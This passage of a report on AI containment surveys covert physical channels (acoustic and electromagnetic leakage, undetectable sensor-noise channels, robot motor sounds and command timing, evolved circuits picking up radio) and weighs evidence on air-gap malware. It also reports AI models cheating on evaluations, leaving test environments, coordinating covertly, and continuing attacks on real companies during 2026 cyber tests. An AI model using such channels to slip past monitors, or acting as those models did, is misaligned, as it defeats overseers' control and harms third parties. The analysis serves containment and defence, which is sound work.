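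Reading text was much harder than recognising a website. In a test with single words in very large letters, the software's first guess was right for 56 of 100 recordings, and the correct word was among its top five guesses for 72. The test gives no evidence that software could read a page of normal print from a microphone recording.

In *Lend Me Your Ear* (2022), Genkin, Nissan and colleagues found that a PC's built-in microphone also records traces of the processor's work. The microphone's wiring picks up these traces as electromagnetic leakage from inside the computer, not as sound. Enough of the leakage survived the compression used for internet calls to support three attacks: recovering a secret key for digital signatures, detecting which web page the victim was loading, and noticing that a hidden opponent was waiting nearby in the game Counter-Strike. The attacker ran no code on the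 victim's machine and only analysed the audio that the victim was already sending.

Distance and shielding, the usual defences against leakage, don't stop that last method, because the microphone is inside the victim's own machine and the call transmits the signal to any location. A voice agent on a call receives the same audio. To extract the information, it would still need access to sufficiently detailed audio and a classifier trained for the job, since understanding speech doesn't require this faint background signal.

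### Messages hidden in normal control

The confinement problem also arises in industrial plants, where a program with no speaker, screen or outside network link can leak information through the equipment it operates. A power station may separate its safety systems from its data-collection systems with a firewall or a "data diode", which lets data through in one direction only, but both sets of systems still connect to the same physical process. In *The leaky actuator*, Herzberg and Kfir showed how corrupted equipment could use that process to communicate between the two sets. Small variations in what an actuator does, such as the setting of a valve, can reach a sensor on the other side through the water or gas that the plant controls.

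A companion paper, *The chatty-sensor* (2019), describes the reverse channel, from a sensor to an actuator. The two devices never communicate directly. An uncompromised controller sits between them and follows a simple rule, such as turning on the heating when the temperature falls below 20°C. Every sensor makes small random errors, and when the true temperature is very close to 20°C, those errors determine exactly when the heating comes on. A corrupted sensor can choose its errors, so it has some influence over the commands that the actuator later receives.

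Herzberg and Kfir called this channel "provably covert". According to *The Chatty-Sensor*, the distribution of the corrupted sensor's noise is indistinguishable from that of an uncorrupted sensor with comparable specifications. A monitor checking for unusual readings would find none, and a second, more accurate thermometer would reveal only the small errors expected of any such sensor. Most of the detectors in earlier sections look for anomalies, such as unexplained ultrasound or unusual memory use, and the proof rules out this approach for the sensor's readings.

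The result rests on strong assumptions. The attacker must have corrupted both devices beforehand, probably through the supply chain or a maintenance visit. The controller must act on a threshold, and the process must spend time close enough to it for noise to matter. At 15°C, for example, the heating stays on regardless of small errors. The proof covers whether the channel can be detected, not how fast it sends data, and a plant whose controller acts a few times an hour would carry very little information.

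Neither paper is about AI, but the reasoning also applies to robots, because robots work through physical actions that other devices and people can observe. A firewall that confirms a robot received only permitted commands can't rule out that the pauses between the robot's movements carry information.

### What a robot's movements reveal

The sound of a robot's motors can reveal its task even when the robot is not trying to communicate. *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel* (2022) considered a technician recording a nearby robot with a smartphone. Motors sound different depending on which joint moves and how, so the researchers trained a neural network to recognise individual movements. It was right about 75% of the time or more for movements at the minimum speed and distance. The researchers also recorded whole warehouse routines, such as picking up an object and placing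 it elsewhere.

Speed and distance were harder to recover from the robot's sound than from its radio emissions. A rival company might still learn a lot from the order of the movements. The paper's more worrying example is a surgical robot, whose sounds could help someone work out which operation a patient had.

Encryption hides the content of a robot's messages, but an observer can usually still see each message's size and when it was sent. Tang, Barradas and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023), identified a robot arm's actions from the pattern of its encrypted commands. Padding messages to a standard size or changing their timing can obscure the pattern, but a robot moves less smoothly if its commands are delayed for long.

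Operators can also use the sound of the motors to check that a robot has carried out its command, as *WaveVerif* (2025) proposed. Movements along the three axes sound different, and a trained classifier compares a recording of the robot with the command. This check is attractive for containment because it doesn't rely on the robot's own logs, which a compromised robot could falsify.

The value of a verifier depends on its error rate. One that was wrong about a quarter of movements, as the smartphone attack could be, would flag about 25 of every 100 correct movements. An eavesdropper can use a partly correct reconstruction, but a monitor that stops the robot every few seconds is useless. Checking a movement against a known command is easier than identifying it without one, so a verifier should do better than an eavesdropper with the same microphone. However, it would catch only wrong movements,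 so a robot that did exactly what it was told but used the pause beforehand to convey information would pass.

### What left a Unitree G1

The best-documented case of a commercial humanoid robot sending out data is the Unitree G1, a relatively cheap model from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. It has depth cameras, two microphones, a lidar and motion sensors. In September 2025, researchers led by the robot-security company Alias Robotics published two accounts of what it transmitted. The case involved none of the subtle effects described above.

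Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded the robot's outgoing reports for ten minutes, capturing them before encryption. Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent between 4.5 and 4.6 kilobytes to an outside server. Each report contained:

- battery voltages, currents and temperatures
- the robot's orientation, with the torque and temperature of every joint
- a list of which services were switched on, including motion, voice and perception
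- processor load, memory use and storage

The reports travelled over MQTT, a common messaging system for connected devices, inside standard internet encryption. The connection began within five seconds of the robot's software starting and restored itself if interrupted. It was an ordinary network connection that a firewall can detect and block. No part of the audit depended on a breached air gap or a motor acting as an antenna.

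#### Whether the robot sent sound and pictures

The published accounts are inconsistent on whether the G1 sends audio and visual data to external servers. The abstract of the longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), includes both in what the robot sent, but its conclusions list only battery, motion, motor and service data. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their inspection was too limited to confirm that the robot was using its microphones and cameras for surveillance.

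Without the contents of the traffic, the reported data rates don't show what the robot was sending either. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, or 1.3 megabytes a day. The same paper gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for connections to two servers. The higher rate is more than 8,000 times what the reports account for and would be enough for compressed video, but it may include other traffic or short bursts.

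| Data | Where the researchers found it | Evidence that it left the building |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, orientation and service status | Reports to an outside server every 300 seconds | Captured and read |
| Sound, video and lidar | Unencrypted streams between the robot's own programs, readable on the local network | None captured |
| Conversations with the robot | A chat service with a connection to another outside server | The connection existed; no transcripts captured |

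The local streams are a weakness regardless of what Unitree collects, because someone on the same part of the network could listen through the robot's microphones without installing anything on it. The researchers also found that the microphones recorded continuously, with no indicator to warn people nearby.

The researchers then ran an AI security agent on the G1's own processor. It mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers and planned attacks on them, but the researchers did not let it log in with the robot's credentials. This may be the most useful part of the audit for containment, because an agent running on a robot starts inside the robot's trusted connections and may reach services that would reject it from anywhere else.

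#### Unitree's reply and later developments

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only after the user authorises it, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Connected robots send basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the local region. Unitree also said it does not collect private or sensitive data without consent.

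The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because battery voltages and joint temperatures are plausibly "health status", and the researchers' captured reports contain little else. The two sides still differ over whether users had meaningfully agreed and whether the servers are under Chinese control. The dispute about sound and video remains open because neither side has published a capture that would resolve it.

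A separate flaw in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's robots let a nearby attacker take full control of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. The researchers said they had contacted the company in May and that it had stopped replying in July. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

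Unitree had faced a similar complaint about an older robot, the Go1. It blamed hackers who had obtained the key to an outside company's remote-access service, and said newer models were unaffected (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, Axios, 2025).

A year after the audit, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relies on reporting by Tech Times, described new flaws disclosed in August 2026 and found no independent audit of the whole robot. Researchers had not documented a public update that fixed the Bluetooth flaw. The US Federal Communications Commission had added Unitree to its national security list in July, but that decision is not evidence of what a particular G1 transmits.

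Unitree has attracted this attention partly because researchers can afford to take its robots apart. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech institute CIIRC, notes that status reports and remote updates are now standard in humanoid robots. Operators of other brands should therefore expect an outgoing connection too, and can check for one with ordinary network tools.

### Who sets the motor signals

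How much information an AI system could pass through a robot's body depends on whether it only names a destination or sets the force in each joint. Between these extremes, it can write a program that controls the joints or send directions to a pretrained policy, a neural network trained to walk or grasp.

In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues compared these arrangements for the AI company Anthropic. The interface mattered as much as the model. A model could steer a four-legged robot through simple environments by sending commands for forward, sideways and turning speed to a pretrained walking policy. Models mostly failed when given direct control of the joints, and none could make a simulated G1 stand up from the floor. Models that directed the hand movements of a simulated robot arm themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks.

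The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time, which required about 83 commands a second. They produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model chose its next move, so even these weak results were better than the models could have achieved on a real robot.

#### The results by November 2026

General-purpose models improved quickly after that. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

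OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra made no mistakes on three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model succeeded in every scene that only required walking the robot to a goal. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

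The piano result implies that removing a robot's speaker as a containment measure does not silence the robot if it has hands and something to strike. Anyone in the room would hear the sound.

Tests on physical robots show similar progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the robotics company XDOF gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks and repeated each 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed.

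Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked general language models first and second in an index of many such benchmarks, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations and has an interest in the subject, but its article stresses that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

#### A planner and a controller together

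Google DeepMind divides robot control between models. Parada (2026) introduced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in order with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains that a companion model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

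The 96% is not comparable with Astra's 61 out of 100. The factory robot did one well-defined job, and Google did not disclose how many times the robot tried or how long it took. The simulated G1 attempted ten different jobs in unfamiliar rooms.

How the work is divided between the models matters more here than the score. A planning model that can only name the next bracket could still affect the order and timing of the actions, if the surrounding software let it choose them. The model that moves the arms controls motion much more finely, and therefore also the sound of the motors. Even if an operator restricted the planner to a short list of commands, they would still need to consider what the arm-moving model can do.

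A language model that reasons slowly can still control a robot's motors by writing a control program, which then runs at the robot's speed without further reasoning from the model. *Robot-Use Agents* lists delays between commands as a current limitation, along with lower reliability than established robot software. In Anthropic's tests, several models were hundreds of times too slow to balance a simulated four-legged robot command by command, but programs they wrote kept it balanced for almost two seconds. An agent that can run its own code on a robot may therefore have motor-level control even if its operator gives it only general instructions such as "tidy the kitchen".

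## A circuit that became a radio without being asked

People worked out how to use each of the channels described so far, but in an experiment on automatic circuit design, a computer program found one that nobody had planned. Bird and Layzell reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that some of the program's circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The researchers had set the program a different task and had not provided an aerial.

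### How the program searched

The task was to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a design without any.

According to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003), the program had ten transistors to work with, on a board with about 1,500 electronic switches. The switches determined which parts were connected, so a list of switch settings described a complete circuit. A computer could set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second.

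The program was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with random lists, builds and scores the circuit that each one describes, and makes a new set of lists from the better ones by swapping sections and changing a few settings at random. Then it repeats the process. It tested every circuit on the real board, not in simulation, and used this score:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

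Here a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency, both taken from 20 samples over 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies among the samples are f_min and f_max, f_target is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest at exactly 25 kHz and is a fifth lower at 20 or 30 kHz. The ratio in the middle is higher when the frequency is steadier. It is 1 if the frequency is constant and 0.8 if it varies between 20 and 25 kHz.

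The first term, a, rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell added it because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score that counted only oscillation would have given the search nothing to improve. The researchers also kept 50 Hz interference from the British mains from counting as oscillation by scoring output at 60 Hz or below only for its strength.

### Circuits that scored well without oscillating

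Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope, which displays a changing voltage, showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their frequency fluctuated rapidly, and their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, compared with at least 100 for the genuine oscillators.

Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals only had to look steady for the two milliseconds of the test, which is 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

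To pick up such weak signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input with a very high electrical resistance. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial, and a switch in its "off" position provided a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and fell if that person was electrically earthed, which is good evidence that the input was sensitive. The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is less direct. Bird and Layzell describe no test with the PCs switched off, and they write only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

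Nobody had designed the aerial. An editing error in the 2003 article implied that the researchers had, and the journal later printed a correction.

The word "radio" suggests more than the circuits could do. The PCs leaked radio waves, as all computers do, and the circuits picked them up, but they did not tune in to a station or decode a message. The search had opened an inbound channel into a circuit that was supposed to generate its own signal. Retellings can also overstate the result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes a near-perfect score, while the original paper describes the scores only as high.

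### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Other circuits depended on equipment that the researchers regarded as outside the experiment. In earlier work, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged, because current had been flowing through it to reach zero volts.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even if the iron was switched off. The laboratory had good power supplies and filtered the mains extensively, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances that got through. If the researchers reloaded the same circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if they set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit relied on some starting condition, such as leftover charge, that only one order produced.

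The soldering iron is a small example of an inbound channel through the power supply, because the circuit's output changed when someone unplugged the iron across the room. The oscilloscope raises a different problem for containment, because test results may no longer apply once the operator removes a monitor that affected the system.

### Thompson's tone-detecting chip

An earlier experiment had already produced a circuit whose behavior could not be explained from its wiring diagram. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuits users can reconfigure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. One cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long as a cell takes to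 respond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The program tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations. At five seconds a test, the experiment took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly and used only 32 cells.

Thompson identified those cells by holding others at a constant value and checking that the circuit still worked. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, but holding them constant still made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one part of the circuit disturbs another without a direct connection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, presents electromagnetic coupling as the established explanation, but Thompson's paper lists it only as one possibility.

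#### Whether the results transfer

These circuits depended heavily on the hardware and conditions in which they had evolved. When Thompson moved the best one to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and copied it to three others of the same model. Two of the copies produced no output, and the third produced a different signal. Refrigerating the original chip delayed its normal output by several minutes.

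The effect is therefore not limited to 1990s hardware. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) also reports a successful repeat of Thompson's tone experiment on a current chip.

This fragility makes an accidental channel less useful to an attacker, because a channel that works on one machine may fail on another of the same model. Not all physical channels are this fragile, since the radio reception that Staat and colleagues found carried over between copies of the same board.

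### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell argued that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new sensor the way their board did. Whoever writes a simulation must specify how each outside influence affects each part. They include only the influences they consider relevant, because modelling everything would take too much computing power. A search inside the simulation can combine those influences in surprising ways, but it cannot use one that is missing. A simulated version of the experiment would have contained no radio waves from the PCs unless someone had already suspected that the waves mattered.

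Two simulations in the same paper support the argument. One tested a route the researchers already suspected by representing the oscilloscope as a resistance. The simulated circuit worked, which confirmed the instrument's role. The other was meant to explain the genuine oscillators, which worked by a route the researchers didn't understand. It included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

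Simulations can also surprise their designers when agents exploit flaws in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues retell a hide-and-seek experiment in which the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes and the hiders pushed ramps out through the walls. A containment test in simulation can therefore show an escape that would be impossible in reality or miss one that would work.

The main danger in testing a robot in simulation is a false pass. A simulator might model the robot's joints, collisions and camera images, but not the sound of its motors, the radio emissions from its cables or its gyroscope's response to speech. No agent could leak information through those channels during the test, so a clean result would provide no evidence about them.

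The simulator could still provide evidence about the channels it models. It could record which commands the agent sends and whether the robot leaves its permitted area. It could also reveal a message hidden in the pauses between movements if it reproduced the timing accurately.

A test on the real robot includes the missing physics, but only under the conditions of that test. The circuits that failed when someone unplugged the soldering iron would have passed any test during which it stayed plugged in. For a similar problem, Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, but was not certain this would work because no test could cover every combination. A robot operator could likewise test several robots in different rooms, with the monitors, chargers and other devices that will be nearby in normal use.

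### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Bird and Layzell named three properties that a device needs in order to develop new sensors. It must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed roles, and those parts must respond to many kinds of stimulus. The only earlier example they knew of was a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Metal threads grew between electrodes in a chemical solution, and Pask supplied more current when the device behaved as desired. After about half a day of training, it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

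The sensors on a robot controlled by a language model respond to more than their designers intended, but the robot's parts mostly have fixed roles. The model usually acts through tools and drivers, so it cannot normally rewire a circuit board to turn the tracks into an aerial. A model with permission to reconfigure an FPGA would be much closer to the original experiments.

The searches also received far more feedback than a language model does on an ordinary task. Thompson's program ran about 250,000 tests, and each produced a score that depended directly on the circuit's electrical output. A language model makes far fewer attempts, and the text or images its tools return would rarely show that it had affected a radio signal.

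Training is a better comparison because it can also involve a very large number of scored attempts. Dharna and colleagues describe how CycleGAN, an image-processing system from 2017, developed a hidden channel during training. Its task was to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the photographs from the maps. A map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, but the training rewarded accurate reconstruction, so the system learned to store the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see.

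No one designed CycleGAN to hide information, but the part that hid the detail and the part that recovered it were trained together, and successful recovery lowered the training loss for both. An agent trying to send a signal to a stranger's phone would have no receiver trained alongside it unless someone supplied one.

In another respect, the comparison understates what a language model could do. The genetic algorithms had no built-in knowledge of electronics and had to find each route by trial and error. A language model may have learned about physical channels from published research, and it can write programs.

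#### Evidence from software

There is strong evidence that current models take unintended routes in software. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

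Other evaluators have found the same tendency. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that some agents have even left their test environments.

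Like the circuits that amplified radio waves, these agents could score well without doing the task as intended. Their cheating makes it more plausible that a model would use a physical shortcut if one were easily available and improved its score, but it is not evidence that a model could find one. The published work described so far includes no case of an AI model discovering a physical channel unprompted. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an evaluation that checks an agent's files, code and test results would not normally detect a sound or a change in radio emissions.

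## What has been used outside the laboratory

No publicly confirmed attack has involved malware sending data across an air gap by sound or radio, although spies have had far longer than AI models to try physical channels, and stronger reasons to. The known attacks on air-gapped systems relied on USB drives. Advertisers have routinely used near-ultrasound in shops and phone apps. When AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, they did so over the internet.

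### ESET's 17 frameworks

The best evidence on attackers comes from the Slovak security company ESET (2021), which compared every publicly known malware framework for air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. ESET counted 17, some produced 15 years apart. It drew on published findings from more than 10 organisations and some analysis of its own.

The field had no precise definition of what to count, so ESET counted malware that gives an attacker an offline, covert way to communicate with an isolated machine, either in both directions or only outwards. This definition doesn't require a USB drive, and a framework that sent data by sound or radio would have qualified, so ESET's main finding doesn't simply follow from the definition.

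In what ESET calls a "connected" framework, the attacker works remotely. The malware first infects a computer with internet access. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the drive picks up the malware, carries it to the isolated machine and may later bring stolen files back. The rarer "offline" framework involves no internet-connected computer, and the evidence suggests that someone on site prepares the drive and collects the data.

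All 17 frameworks were built for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to move data across the air gap. ESET found no actual or suspected use of "covert physical transmission", its term for the kind of channel that Guri's laboratory studies. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attacker could not update the malware or send it new commands.

The same article mentions "alleged sightings" of attacks that used covert physical transmission. This seems to conflict with the finding of no suspected use, but that finding most likely covers only the 17 frameworks. ESET adds that nobody has publicly analysed a peer-reviewed case.

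The best-known claim of this kind is badBIOS. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described a persistent malware infection that seemed to let computers exchange data through their speakers and microphones after Ruiu had removed their network hardware. Other specialists found nothing malicious in the files Ruiu shared. Hanspach and Goetz's laptop network showed that this kind of acoustic communication was feasible, but Ruiu's claim remains unconfirmed.

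### Frameworks reported since 2021

Later discoveries fit the same pattern. In October 2024, ESET described two sets of tools that an espionage group called GoldenJackal had used against isolated computers. The group attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019, then used newer tools to repeatedly attack a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that both sets of tools copied files to a hidden folder on a USB drive and sent them to the attackers once someone connected the drive to an online computer.

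In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes malware that uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data back. Another tool in the campaign can record sound and video, but Park reports no use of sound to transmit data. Park names no air-gapped victim, and the decoy document suggests that the target was someone interested in North Korean media. The report is therefore better evidence of what the malware can do than of a theft from an isolated network.

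USB malware also remains common outside air-gap attacks. Mühr and Chung, in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*, describe a worm discovered in August 2025 that spreads on USB drives. It runs only on devices with internet addresses in Thailand, so it is weaker evidence about isolated machines.

Laboratory channels have become much faster. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) describes a method from Shandong University that uses faint radio signals from a video cable and reached a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second. A one-gigabyte file would take about 16 minutes at that rate, compared with about seven and a half hours for BitJabber. The method needs no administrator rights. A fibre-optic video link is one possible defence. Low speed is no longer a good general explanation for why attackers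 would avoid these channels.

### What investigators could have missed

Attacks that would contradict ESET's finding may have gone undetected. Security companies discover much malware through telemetry, the reports that their software sends from customers' computers, but isolated machines send none. ESET calls this a "significant blind spot" and says it delays the discovery of malware on air-gapped networks. Several of the 17 frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

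The blind spot probably also makes USB attacks easier to find than attacks by sound or radio. A connected framework leaves programs on an ordinary online computer, where security software may detect them. Malware that sent sound to a spy's own phone would leave no programs on such a computer.

The evidence can be incomplete even for a documented attack such as GoldenJackal's. ESET first described the 2019 tools five years after the attack on the embassy. It never observed the program that copied files from the isolated computer to the USB drive. It inferred that one existed because it had found another program, on an online computer, that collected files from such drives. The inference is convincing, but ESET could not examine the part of the attack most relevant to this report.

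The strongest evidence against the objection is three frameworks that ESET knew only from Vault 7, a leak of US Central Intelligence Agency documents. Their discovery did not depend on telemetry, and they also used USB drives. The agency had the money and skill to build something more exotic, but three examples from one organisation cannot show what others have built.

The number of known cases is also small. GoldenJackal's two sets of tools and the APT37 malware bring the total to about 20. If one framework in seven used sound or radio, a random sample of 20 would contain none that did about 5% of the time. The known frameworks are not a random sample, so the true share could be higher than one in seven.

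Convenience may explain the pattern better than any technical obstacle, since the USB drive that brings the malware in can often take the data out. A drive also carries far more data than most physical channels. ESET advises defenders to deal with known attack methods before theoretical ones, starting with measures such as disabling USB ports. That is sensible advice for most organisations, but the 17 frameworks provide little evidence about what a determined attacker would do once an operator had closed every port.

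### Near-ultrasound in shops and apps

Advertisers had no other easy way to learn which television programmes a phone's owner watched and which shops the owner visited, so they used near-ultrasound. A television or a shop's loudspeaker can play a short near-ultrasound signal, called a beacon, that identifies the programme or shop. An app on a nearby phone picks up the beacon through the microphone and reports it over the internet.

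In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 12 app developers whose Android apps contained code from SilverPush, a company that sold tracking based on audio beacons in television broadcasts. The code could listen for the beacons even when the owner was not using the app. The commission warned the developers that they might be breaking the law if they gave users the impression that the apps did not monitor what they watched. SilverPush had said publicly that its service was not in use in the United States at the time.

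*Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2017), by Arp, Quiring and colleagues, reported 234 Android apps that constantly listened for ultrasonic beacons without the user's knowledge. The researchers also detected beacons in 4 of the 35 shops they checked in two European cities and in some web media, but found none in television streams from seven countries. The study therefore provided much stronger evidence of apps listening than of broadcasters sending beacons.

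Phone software has since made hidden listening harder. Android 9, released in 2018, stopped idle apps from using the microphone in the background. Later versions of Android and iOS show an indicator when an app is using the microphone. Near-ultrasound is also used openly, for example to let a laptop detect that it is in the same room as a video-conferencing system. Arp and colleagues' count is nearly ten years old, so it does not show how many apps still listen for advertising beacons in 2026.

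Beacons are the clearest evidence that near-ultrasound works in ordinary places with ordinary equipment, but the advertisers' task was much easier than a spy's. A beacon only has to identify a programme or a shop, which takes very few bits, and it can repeat its signal throughout the programme or the shop's opening hours. Above all, people had already installed the receiving apps on their own phones, whereas a spy would have to arrange a receiver.

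### AI models that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target is fictional, and the test environment should have no internet connection.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of the runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside testing company Irregular had left a connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment.

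The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as serious.

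In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The strongest support for this came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

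Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, which is one of the more reassuring findings for containment. Anthropic also found no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. A model trying to send a secret message would have behaved differently, so these incidents look more like the use of access that was left open than an attempt to escape.

#### Meta and Google

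Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes the company's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a security flaw at another company.

Google's case became public in September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular. Google said that the model had misidentified the systems as part of the test and had stopped each time it identified them as real. The headline's "breakout" is misleading if it suggests that Gemini defeated a sandbox. Irregular said the cause was the same issue that had affected other laboratories, and Meta had said that its own case involved no sandbox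 escape.

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that models from several developers will use an open connection. In Anthropic's tests, models did so even after being told in the prompt that none existed. These cases all involved the same testing company, so they are not independent evidence that containment fails in many different ways.

In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, criticised the developers for not monitoring their models in real time. Anthropic also wrote in its July account that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Two of the three organisations in that account had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

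#### The OpenAI case

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's incident, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to reach the internet. Osmonbekov adds that OpenAI later discovered that, before the breach, its models had used an internal message board to help one another.

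| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | Route to the internet | Systems reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Unknown software vulnerability | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
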